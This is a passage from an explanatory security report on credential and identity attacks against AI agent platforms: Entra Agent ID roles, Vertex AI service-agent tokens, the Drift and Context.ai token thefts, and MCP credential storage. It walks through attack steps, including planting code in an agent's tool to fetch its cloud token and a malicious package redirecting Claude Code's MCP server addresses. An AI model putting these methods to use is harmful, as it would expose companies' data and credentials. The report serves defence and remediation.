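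Entra did not check whether the service principal belonged to an agent. Silverfort suspects the cause was two of the role's permissions, which let its holder change the owners of agent identities and of blueprint principals (the records that represent blueprints in a company's directory). Both kinds of account are service principals, and Entra apparently applied the permissions to service principals in general. This explanation was inferred without access to Entra's internals, but it fits the behaviour Silverfort saw.

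Silverfort also tried to make the role's holder an owner of application objects, but Entra blocked the attempt. Microsoft lists separate permissions for changing an application's owners and changing a service principal's owners, so a fault in one check would not necessarily affect the other. The two permissions that Silverfort suspects of causing the problem apply only to service principals.

The shared foundation is probably not the whole explanation, because agents' application objects also resemble those of ordinary applications. Compass Security (2026), another security firm, compares a blueprint to an application's registration, the record that defines it. Microsoft presumably limited the check to agents for application objects and forgot to do so for service principals. Refusing access to application objects didn't protect customers, because a service principal can have its own credentials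 and the attacker didn't need the application object.

Being able to add a credential to an application and act as that application is not always a flaw. Microsoft warns companies in its documentation that the holder of another role, Application Administrator, can do this and may gain rights they do not otherwise have. The Agent ID Administrator role gave its holder a similar power, but its description covered only agents.

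### Two applications at Harrow

Joan is now also Harrow Freight's Agent ID Administrator. Harrow has two ordinary applications in Entra. One creates accounts for new employees and closes the accounts of those who leave. Whoever installed it gave its service principal the Global Administrator role because that was the quickest way to stop the error messages. The other shows bookings on a screen outside each meeting room and can only read the rooms' calendars.

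Before the fix, Joan could have taken over either application with the same three steps. Through the first application, she could have reset the directors' passwords, read their email and made her own account a Global Administrator. Silverfort demonstrated this kind of attack by using a test account with only the Agent ID Administrator role to take over a service principal with the Global Administrator role.

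Through the second application, Joan would have learned only who had booked the meeting room. If that had been Harrow's only application, she would have gained almost nothing from the flaw. Most of the danger at Harrow came from the excessive rights somebody had given the first application, perhaps years before Joan got her role.

Removing Joan's role afterwards would not have ended her access, because she would still have had the credential and, as an owner, could have added another.

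Outside attackers also want to act as applications. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an AI tool for attacking systems, to search GitHub for applications' secrets, and then acted as those applications inside the companies that used them. These attackers needed a secret that somebody had published by mistake, whereas an attacker who had taken over an Agent ID Administrator's account could have created a new one.

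### How many companies had something to take over

Silverfort examined its customers' directories and found that about 99% contained at least one privileged service principal. A little over half of the customers used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100.

Silverfort does not give the number of customers, and companies that buy identity security are probably larger than average and have more applications. The 99% figure is still believable, because a single application with excessive rights puts a company in that group.

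These figures do not show how many companies were exposed, because an attacker also needed the Agent ID Administrator role, and Silverfort found that few customers were using it. If a company's Global Administrators managed its agents themselves, nobody there could gain from the flaw, though using the company's most powerful accounts for routine work was a separate problem.

### The fix, and what it leaves in place

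Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April, 39 days after the report. Silverfort published its findings on 23 April. Customers did not need to install anything because Microsoft runs Entra itself.

Entra now blocks attempts to use the role to change the owners of a service principal that does not belong to an agent. According to The Hacker News, such an attempt returns a "Forbidden" error. This stops the attack at its first step, but any owner or credential added before the fix probably remains until someone removes it.

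*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily record of edits, shows that Microsoft replaced "agent service principals" with "agent identity blueprint principals" when it rewrote the role's description in June. The new phrase is harder to mistake for a reference to ordinary applications' accounts.

The role still gives its holder control of the agents themselves. Compass Security ran about 460 tests after the fix to see which roles and permissions allowed which changes. Agent ID Administrators, AI Administrators and the owners of a blueprint could all add credentials to the blueprint and so act as any agent under it. Application Administrators could not. This control over agents is part of the role's purpose, but it can be as dangerous as the original flaw if one of the agents has powerful rights.

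Some agents can have such rights despite Microsoft's restrictions. Compass tried to give agents 1,041 permissions, and Entra blocked 97 of them. The 944 it allowed included six Microsoft Graph permissions that Compass considers dangerous. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs read and change a company's Microsoft data. For example, Entra blocks a permission to read and write all applications but allows one to read and update them, which is enough to add a credential to an existing application.

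Another of the six permissions allows an agent to assign administrator roles. In a demonstration, Compass used the account of a blueprint's owner to add a credential, logged in as an agent that had this permission, and made the owner a Global Administrator. The owner didn't need an administrator role beforehand, but someone had to have already given the agent the permission.

Microsoft could narrow this gap by also blocking permissions that have nearly the same effect as those it already blocks. Until then, a company can withhold the six permissions from its agents and protect blueprint owners' accounts as carefully as administrators' accounts. Compass did its research in about two weeks on a product that was changing quickly, so Microsoft may since have blocked some of the six permissions.

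Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* recommends granting the Agent ID Administrator role only for limited periods and reviewing assignments every quarter.

An outsider can also get an agent into a company's directory by persuading an administrator to approve it. In Compass's test, the attacker created a blueprint in his own directory and sent an administrator at another company a link to approve it. Once the administrator agreed, the attacker could create agents in that company's directory that inherited the permissions the administrator had approved. He then used one of these agents to add a credential to an existing application.

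Compass found that a blueprint could always create new agents, even if neither Entra's administration pages nor Microsoft Graph listed that right as granted. The attacker kept the blueprint's credential in his own directory, where the victim could not delete it. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes the same attack route and notes that agent identities can be abused in many of the same ways as ordinary applications. As with ordinary applications, an administrator should check who published the blueprint, why the company needs it and which permissions it requests before approving it.

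### What to look for in the logs

A company that assigned the Agent ID Administrator role before 9 April 2026 should check whether anyone misused it. Silverfort reports no real attacks, but one would have been easy to miss because changing an application's owner can look like routine administration.

Investigators first need to list everyone who held the role before the fix. They can then search Entra's audit logs for owners these people added to service principals, and for credentials later added to the same service principals. An Agent ID Administrator had no reason to become an owner of the payroll system's account.

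According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other types of account by default, and they record changes to both in the same category. To find out whether an account belongs to an agent, investigators have to take its identifier from the log and look it up in the directory.

Searching for Joan's name would reveal only the first two steps, because Entra would record her later actions under the application's name. Investigators would need to review the application's logins after it received the new credential, looking for unfamiliar network addresses or work the application does not normally do.

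If the company no longer has logs from that period, it can still list the current owners and credentials of every privileged service principal and ask the responsible team to explain each one. Both need checking because an attacker could have removed himself as an owner but kept a credential. Deleting an unexplained credential does not remove any administrator account that the attacker created with it.

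Silverfort recommends alerts for new owners and new credentials on service principals with powerful rights. The alert for new owners is probably more useful, because companies routinely replace expiring credentials but seldom change who owns an application.

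## Google Vertex AI: borrowing the identity of a managed agent

On Google Cloud, an attacker may only need to get his own code running in the right place, whereas in Entra he had to add a credential to an application before he could act as it. This is because Google Cloud gives running code a credential on request. In 2026 two security firms used this to take over service identities in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models and agents.

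### How running code gets a token

Suppose Harrow Freight runs an AI agent on Google Cloud that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The agent reads delivery records from Harrow's cloud storage, and the storage service has to verify the agent's identity. Harrow could put a key in the agent's code, but anyone who copied the code would also get the key, which might work for years.

Google Cloud avoids this with a metadata service, which programs can reach only from the machine they run on. The agent gets access in four steps:

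1. When Harrow deploys the agent, Google Cloud attaches a service account to the machine that will run it.
2. The agent's code asks the metadata service for a token.
3. The metadata service returns an access token for that account, which usually expires after about an hour.
4. The code sends the token to the storage service, which checks what the account may do.

Harrow has no long-lived key to protect. But the metadata service can identify only the machine a request came from, not the program that sent it or who wrote that program. Malicious code on the machine can therefore request a token just as the agent does, and request another when it expires. Some cloud servers require a special header, but code on the machine can add it.

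Blocking all such requests to the metadata service would break legitimate software. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* includes a sample agent that queries the service for a harmless project number.

### Google's service agents

The account attached to the machine is often a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's data. Despite the name, it is not an AI agent. Google Cloud's *Service agents* lists many of them, most with a role that Google grants automatically on the customer's project. A project groups cloud resources, so a role that allows reading storage on the project covers all the storage in it.

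Harrow's administrators did not create this account and may never have noticed it. It appears on their permissions page only if they tick a box to include roles granted by Google.

An agent or training job in Vertex AI acts with the rights of its own account, not those of the person who created it. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese version of its access guide, had documented this by May 2025. It added that those rights might include reading all the files in the project's storage and all its data in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. Someone without access to Harrow's payroll files might therefore be able to run an agent or job that can open them.

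### Two routes to a service agent's token

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security firm XM Cyber, describes two ways for a user with few permissions to obtain a service agent's token.

| | Agent Engine | Ray on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting permission | `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` | `aiplatform.persistentResources.get` and `aiplatform.persistentResources.list` |
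| Who might have it | Someone who maintains an AI agent | Anyone with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role |
| Account taken over | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Custom Code Service Agent |
| What the token reached | Chats, agents' memories and stored files | Stored files, BigQuery data and logs, to read and write |

Agent Engine runs AI agents that customers have written. These agents have tools, which are pieces of code the model can call, and anyone allowed to update an agent can change that code. Shparaga and Hasson hid their own code in a currency conversion tool. When someone next used the tool, the code gave the pair control of the agent's machine, and they requested the service agent's token from there.

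They did not need any rights to the victim's storage, because Agent Engine collected the new code from a storage bucket (a container for files) and accepted anyone's public bucket. Google's current instructions also describe how to deploy code without a bucket, so restricting access to storage would not stop someone from changing an agent.

With the token, an attacker could read all the chat sessions, the files in the project's buckets and the agents' memories (notes an agent keeps between conversations). The permissions Shparaga and Hasson list cover every operation on memories, so the attacker could presumably also plant false information for an agent to use later.

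The second route was easier. Ray is an open-source tool for spreading AI work across many machines, and Vertex AI can run a group of these machines, called a cluster, for a customer. Suppose Harrow uses a cluster to forecast delivery times, and Tom, the dispatcher, has the Viewer role so that he can check whether the forecast has finished. Google's website would show him a link to an interactive shell, a window for typing commands, on the cluster's main machine. Clicking it would give him root access, or full control of that machine. He could then request the token and use it to read or change data that the Viewer role did not cover.

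The Custom Code Service Agent's role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which could have made the damage worse. But this token's scopes, which limit the services a Google token works with regardless of the account's role, blocked such requests.

Shparaga and Hasson call both routes confused deputy attacks. The term fits loosely, since their attacker goes beyond misdirecting a program to run his own commands on its machine and take its token.

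### A flaw or an unsafe default

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything. XM Cyber's report still mentioned no fix in August 2026, although firms do not always update old posts. Microsoft, by contrast, had treated its agent role's excessive access as a fault and corrected it.

Google has a good defense of Agent Engine. On any cloud platform, a program needs an account, and anyone who can rewrite the program can use that account's rights, as Google had documented. If the account started with no rights, every new agent would fail until someone worked out which permissions it needed.

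But that doesn't explain why an agent that answers questions about deliveries should be able to read payroll files. Google chose the default role, and most customers probably never looked at it. The best alternative, giving agents separate identities, was not ready. In November 2025, two months before XM Cyber's report, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended it only for test environments.

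The Ray route is much harder to justify, because a role for viewing a cluster should not let someone run commands on it. Google applies a stricter rule to ordinary training jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, a user needs permission to create, view and cancel jobs to open a shell on one. If the customer has attached its own service account to the job, the user also needs permission to act as that account.

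Google's Ray documentation also suggests that viewers should not have this access. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, connecting through a cluster's public address requires at least the User role, which is more powerful than Viewer. The shell link let viewers bypass that requirement, much as one n8n node could ignore a restriction that another enforced.

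The same page describes security as a responsibility shared between Google and its customers, whose part includes recreating clusters regularly and configuring custom software images properly. Doing both would still have left viewers with root access. The Ray route is therefore best understood as a missing permission check, while Agent Engine had an unsafe default that customers could change if they knew about it.

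### What a malicious agent could reach

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already examined Vertex AI in November 2024. Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research* describes two attacks from that work. In one, the attacker gained extra privileges through a custom training job. In the other, a malicious model that a company deployed could copy out all the other models the company had fine-tuned (trained further on its own data).

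Unit 42 returned to the subject in 2026 with *Double Agents*. Its researchers built an AI agent with a tool that requested the service agent's token, and deployed it on Agent Engine in a controlled environment. The AI agent then included the token in its reply whenever it was called.

In the attack XM Cyber described, the attacker changed an agent that the company already had. Unit 42 also worried that a company might deploy a malicious agent itself, perhaps after downloading it from a public site where developers share agents. The attacker would then not need an account at the company.

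The token gave Unit 42 read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project. At Harrow, an agent installed to answer questions about deliveries could have read any payroll files, contracts and backups stored in the same project.

The token also worked on some of Google's own systems. Unit 42 downloaded private software images that form the core of Agent Engine and could list other restricted images it had not known about. Ordinary customer accounts could not open the repositories holding these images, so the access came from the service agent's rights.

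Google runs each deployed agent in a separate project that Google manages, and the token also gave access to storage in that project. Unit 42 found deployment files there, one of which named an internal Google storage bucket. The researchers tried to open that bucket but did not have permission.

Google told Unit 42 that the service agent could not alter the images Google uses in production. An attacker who could change those images might have put malicious code into other customers' agents. The attack Unit 42 demonstrated was less serious, though an attacker could still study the code for further flaws.

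Unit 42 also found that customers could not edit the token's scopes, which were very broad and covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. A scope does not grant access by itself, and by default the service agent had no permission to read anyone's email or files in those services. Its limited permissions restricted what the token could do despite the broad scopes, the opposite of the Ray case, in which narrow scopes restricted an account with a powerful role. Keeping both scopes and permissions narrow is safer, because a mistake in one then does less harm.

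The OECD lists the research in its database of AI incidents. Its entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), is an AI-written summary dated 31 March that describes unauthorized access to sensitive customer data. Unit 42 was reporting its own test, though the summary could give the impression of a real breach. Neither Unit 42 nor XM Cyber reported that criminals had used these methods.

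After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the process for deploying agents, so Unit 42's published demonstration may no longer work as written. The change does not necessarily prevent the attack, since different code could make the same request. Google mainly advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account.

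### The defaults today

Google has since renamed much of Vertex AI. The platform is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Agent Engine is called Agent Runtime. According to Google's current setup instructions, a new agent still uses the shared Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the customer chooses something else.

Google now recommends an agent identity, an account that belongs to a single agent. By default, it can write logs, call models and use that agent's own chats and memories, but not those of other agents. The customer has to grant any further permissions.

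Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes another protection. Google ties the agent's token to a certificate in the place where the agent runs, so its services reject a stolen token presented from anywhere else. Customers can switch this off, but Google strongly discourages it.

Certificates would not have stopped an attacker who stayed on the agent's machine, as XM Cyber's researchers could, because he could use the token from there. But he would get only that one agent's rights. For Harrow's delivery agent, that might mean access to its own chats and the delivery records.

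Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that agent identity is generally available for Agent Runtime, but Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still labels it a preview. A cautious company that reads only the second document might keep using the shared account, which is riskier.

Google's documentation is less reassuring about Ray. Google Cloud's *Monitor your Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still tells users to open the shell from a link on the cluster's page, and names no separate permission for doing so. Google may have added a check without documenting it. A customer can find out by trying the link from a test account that has only the Viewer role.

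### Giving each agent only what it needs

The most useful change Harrow can make is to give each agent its own account, either an agent identity or a custom service account. Harrow can then let the delivery agent read the bucket of delivery records and nothing else. Google also lets customers grant a role to every agent in a project at once. This is convenient for basic rights such as logging, but granting storage access this way would recreate the original problem.

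A custom service account can still have too many permissions. Google's instructions suggest giving it the platform's User role, which includes permission to create training jobs. Those jobs may run under the Custom Code Service Agent, which Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御* lists as the account for both training code and Ray. An attacker who took over the agent might therefore be able to start a job and use that account's wider permissions. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than necessary and recommends custom roles, which could leave out permission to create jobs.

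Harrow should also limit who can update an agent, since anyone with that permission can run code with the agent's rights. Moving the payroll files to a separate project would help even if somebody made a mistake with an agent's account, because Google grants the default service agent its role only on the project where the agent runs.

Shparaga and Hasson's advice for Ray is to review everyone with the Viewer role and reserve the two `persistentResources` permissions for people who need to run code on the cluster. Tom could have a custom role without those permissions and get the forecast result by email. Harrow can also choose a narrower service account when it creates a cluster. Google advises customers to recreate clusters at least every 30 days to get security updates, so Harrow could make the change the next time it recreates its cluster.

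Google offers a network perimeter that stops agents from contacting the public internet. The perimeter would have hindered XM Cyber's first attack, in which the agent's machine opened a connection to the researchers. It would not necessarily have stopped Unit 42's agent, which returned the token in an ordinary reply. Users can also open shells on training jobs from outside the perimeter unless the company includes Google's notebooks service in it.

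Separate accounts also make an investigation easier. If ten agents share one service agent, a log entry showing that it read the payroll files does not show which of the ten was responsible. With agent identities, Google's logs show which agent acted and, if it was acting on a user's behalf, which user.

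## Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: stolen access tokens

Companies also give tokens to outside vendors whose AI products need access to their email, files and customer records. The vendor stores these tokens on its servers, so a single break-in can give an attacker access to many companies' systems. This happened to Salesloft customers in August 2025 and to Context.ai users in spring 2026.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

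Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, a business application that holds their customer records and support tickets.

According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens that Drift used to reach its customers' other applications.

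SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains how access to Salesloft's GitHub led to access to its AWS environment. Salesloft kept the secrets for deploying its software in GitHub, so the security of its AWS environment depended on GitHub's. In early September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered GitHub or reached AWS. A later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, partly explains this. The intruder used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user, to look for secrets and copied some from environment variables. How the intruder got the tokens is still unexplained. Salesloft has since stopped using personal access tokens and replaced the secrets found in its code.

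*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the Google Threat Intelligence Group's account of the theft. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were valid, so the intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

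Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The real number is probably between the two, since some of the potentially affected organisations may have lost nothing, and many victims have no duty to announce a breach. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) names some companies that did announce one, including Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company.

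Salesloft's first notices wrongly said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's package of email, files and calendars for companies. Google advised Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised. A company that relied on the first notices would have left its other Drift connections open for about another week.

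Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself. But customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key themselves at the service that issued it.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until the day of the shutdown, so the intruder may have kept some access to Drift after losing the Salesforce tokens.

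### Why the password and the second factor did not help

Suppose Joan connects a chat product to Harrow Freight's Salesforce account. She enters her password and a code from her phone once, when she sets up the connection. After that, the product sends only an access token, and Salesforce checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the data requested. Salesforce can't require a code from Joan's phone because the product may be running while she is away, so a thief who sends the same token passes the same checks.

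Changing Joan's password often doesn't help because, as Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out, OAuth tokens survive password changes. Someone has to revoke either the token itself or Joan's approval of the product.

A thief who also has the refresh token may be able to keep renewing access. Hardt's OAuth standard requires the authorization server to check the application's own credential, if it has one, before renewing a token. This stops a thief who has only the refresh token, but an intruder on the vendor's servers may find both the token and the credential.

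The network address a request comes from can still reveal that an intruder is using a stolen token. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift's genuine requests came from and told the operators of connected applications to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspicious. An application that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have refused the intruder's requests, unless they came through Drift's own servers.

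### Passwords in support tickets

Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. He exported support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities, then searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data. Such a search is easy because the identifiers of long-term AWS keys begin with the same letters, and people who send a password tend to write "password" next to it. He later deleted his export jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still investigate.

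Between 12 and 17 August, attackers stole the text of support tickets from Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys in tickets, but some paste in keys or logs that contain them. Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. It could not replace other companies' passwords, so it told customers to consider anything they had sent in a ticket compromised.

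A credential loses its protection when someone copies it into a support ticket. Suppose Harrow's assistant cannot connect to the invoice database, and someone in finance sends the database's vendor the connection settings, including the password. The assistant encrypts the password and hides it on screen, but the vendor's ticket system treats it as ordinary text that support staff and connected applications can read, perhaps for years. If the vendor has connected Drift to its Salesforce account, a thief with Drift's token can get the password to Harrow's database, even though Harrow has never used Drift.

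Larsen and colleagues recommend that companies scan their Salesforce records for the keys and passwords an intruder would look for, and cancel any they find.

Companies can also connect a product through an account that can access only the records the product needs. A chat agent that collects the names of potential buyers has no obvious need for old support tickets, though one that answers support questions might.

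It is well established that the intruder searched the stolen records for credentials, but much less clear how many he then used. Cloudflare expected him to use them for targeted attacks on the affected companies' customers.

### Consent for one employee and for everyone

In the Drift breach, how much a stolen token exposed also depended on who had approved the connection. Drift Email could reach only the Workspace accounts that someone had connected to it, and Google says the intruder could not have opened any others at the same company. By contrast, an administrator connected Drift to Salesforce once for the whole company, so that token could open the records of every sales and support team.

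In Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, an employee who approves an application normally gives it access only to data that they can open themselves. An administrator can approve an application for the whole organisation. This may only spare employees the approval screen, in which case the application still acts for one employee at a time. The administrator may instead give the application rights of its own, for example to read every mailbox without any employee logging in.

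A theft is far worse when the tool has access rights of its own, rather than only those of the user who connected it. If Tom connects a note-taking tool to his mailbox and a thief steals the token, the thief can read Tom's mail. If Joan has given the tool its own right to read every mailbox, a thief who steals the tool's credential can also read the directors' mail, even if the directors have never heard of the tool. That access would continue even if Tom and Joan both left.

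Requiring an administrator's approval is still a good idea, because someone then looks at the product before it gets any data. But Joan can approve the tool for the few employees who need it without giving it access to everyone's mailbox.

Customers who approved Drift in Salesforce made their data depend on the security of Salesloft's AWS environment. SpecterOps suggests that most of them thought of Drift as just an approved application inside Salesforce.

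### One employee's "Allow All"

A single employee's approval can endanger a company if that employee's account gives access to other systems. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, learned this in April 2026.

Context.ai released an AI office product for individual users in June 2025. Its agents produced documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant those permissions.

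The statements from Context.ai and Vercel (2026) together give the following sequence:

1. An intruder entered Context.ai's AWS environment in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
2. He used one of them to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
3. From there he got into the employee's Vercel account, and then into Vercel's internal systems.
4. He listed and decrypted environment variables belonging to some of Vercel's customers.

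Neither company has explained the third step in detail. A token that can read email would let a thief open login links and password-reset messages, and shared files may contain passwords. Trend Micro also thinks the Workspace account may have served as a login for Vercel's internal tools.

Context.ai noticed the break-in in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the affected servers. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens too. Shutting down the servers could not cancel the tokens, because Google had issued them and would accept them until someone revoked them or they expired. A vendor that finds an intruder near its stored tokens should revoke them all immediately, without waiting for proof of theft. Its customers would have to reconnect the product, which is inconvenient but much better than a break-in.

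CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reported that Context.ai and Vercel each placed some of the blame on the other. Both had a point, because Context.ai lost the tokens and Vercel could have used Workspace's controls to stop employees from giving unreviewed applications such broad access.

### Keys that customers had not marked as sensitive

Vercel's customers often keep API keys and database passwords in environment variables. If a customer marked a variable as sensitive, Vercel would not show its value again. According to Trend Micro, variables were non-sensitive by default, so a database password stayed readable unless the developer marked it as sensitive.

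Trend Micro's comparison of the two types lists non-sensitive variables as unencrypted in storage, which seems to be a mistake. The same article includes a statement by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, that the company encrypts all of them, and Vercel's bulletin describes the intruder decrypting them. Encryption did not protect the values because an account with enough access could read them through a normal product feature.

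Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. Trend Micro counts them all as credentials, but some contain only ordinary settings. Even if only a tenth were credentials, the company would have 50 to 150 keys to replace quickly.

Vercel told customers to replace any key in a variable they had not marked as sensitive, and to do so before deleting a project.

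According to release notes from April 2026, Vercel also made new variables sensitive by default, at least those added with its command-line tool for live and preview versions of an application. Vercel later gave the two types clearer names in *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. The old label "non-sensitive" described how Vercel treated a value, and a developer could easily overlook the label when the value was a password.

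### What the first reports got wrong

The first version of Trend Micro's analysis, dated 20 April, put the start of the attack in June 2024, 22 months before Vercel's announcement, and marked this as "confirmed". A day later Trend Micro corrected the start to about February 2026, roughly two months before the announcement.

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with an infostealer in February, apparently after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Infostealers are malware that copies passwords and tokens from infected computers, and Hudson Rock collects the data they steal. The data stolen from the employee included credentials for Google Workspace and several developer tools.

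Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the attack began there, partly because it had no record of another infection at Context.ai. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention malware. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on one firm's data, and an intruder could have entered in a way that firm's records don't show.

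Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, claimed responsibility for the attack and offered Vercel's data for sale. Hudson Rock accepted that the seller was ShinyHunters. Austin Larsen, who was lead author on Google's Drift report, thought the seller was probably an imposter. Vercel has not attributed the attack to anyone.

The number of victims is still unknown. Vercel first reported that a limited subset of customers was affected, then found a small number of additional accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. On 22 April, The Hacker News (2026) quoted Vercel as saying these compromises predated the incident. Vercel now says only that they appear to be separate and not to have started on its systems.

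CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* quotes Rauch describing a pattern in Vercel's logs of attackers with stolen keys quickly listing as many readable variables as they could. Rauch also strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack. That may be true, but an ordinary script can also list variables quickly, and Vercel has published no evidence that settles the question.

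One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key that he had stored only on Vercel. If he was right, the key was circulating nine days before Vercel told anyone. Trend Micro rightly notes that this single report does not prove Vercel knew by then. The report is still a good reason to act on such warnings immediately. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

### AI logins in stolen data

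Criminals can use an infostealer to copy a working session token from a user's browser, without breaking into a vendor. A website gives the browser this token after a login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. A thief who loads the copy into his own browser may be able to continue the session without a password or second factor.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, published in September 2026, examined a batch of such data that criminals had released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta, which sells login and identity software, counted tokens for companies that offer AI services and checked which had not yet expired.

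| Provider | Different tokens | Not yet expired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (an AI code editor) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta concludes that most of the computers had AI-related session tokens. This conclusion depends on counting Google tokens, but Google uses one login for all its services, so many of the 4,144 computers with those tokens may have belonged to people who only read their email. Anthropic tokens, found on about 7% of the computers, are a better guide to the use of AI products. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI. A thief could send these tokens without being able to read them.

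An unexpired token may also have stopped working, for example because its owner logged out or an employer noticed the theft. Okta does not report trying the session tokens, but its scan found 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That is a small number, but the keys were in a free sample that criminals use to advertise paid subscriptions.

Stolen AI access can be expensive even if the thief only runs models. Okta cites one organisation that lost nearly $1 million and a software architect who received an unexpected bill for $25,000. An administrator's session could be worth more, because a thief with Joan's could try to steal every credential stored in Harrow's assistant.

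Restricting logins to Harrow's own network addresses would block a thief working from elsewhere. Tokens bound to one device could do the same, where the service supports them. Neither measure would stop malware that sends requests from Joan's own computer.

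## Model Context Protocol servers: how tool connections store and check credentials

Infostealers can also collect long-lived keys, because people who connect AI applications to tools through MCP often keep the keys in ordinary files. Who can read such a key depends on where the MCP server runs.

### A server on the user's own machine

Suppose Tom wants the AI application on his laptop to plan delivery routes with a mapping service that accepts only API keys. He installs an MCP server for it, which is a small program that runs on the laptop. The key then travels in four steps:

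1. Tom pastes the key into the application's settings file.
2. When he opens the application, it starts the MCP server and passes it the key, usually as an environment variable.
3. When the model asks for a route, the MCP server attaches the key to a request and sends it to the mapping service.
4. The mapping service checks the key and replies, and the MCP server passes the route to the model.

The application does not have to log in to the MCP server, since both run under Tom's account.

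Tom can read the key in the settings file, and so can the laptop's administrator and any program Tom runs. If Joan's department administers every laptop at Harrow, its staff can read every employee's keys without exploiting a flaw. Running the MCP server in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, does not hide the key. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues at Okta, 2025) reports that anyone able to inspect the container's configuration could read the key there.

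Settings files also list the MCP servers that the application contacts, so a program that can edit these files can redirect a credential. The security firm Mitiga demonstrated this in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* describes how a malicious software package rewrote the servers' addresses during installation, which sent the user's OAuth tokens through the attacker's server. Replacing the tokens might not have helped, because the malicious code could change the addresses again.

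According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied within two days that the attack was out of scope because the user had already consented. Anthropic has a point, since a malicious program running under Tom's account can read his files anyway. Still, warning users whenever a saved server's address changes would make the attack easier to notice.

Claude Code can read shared settings from a project's files, and Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* points out that any contributor can edit those settings.

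### A server on the network

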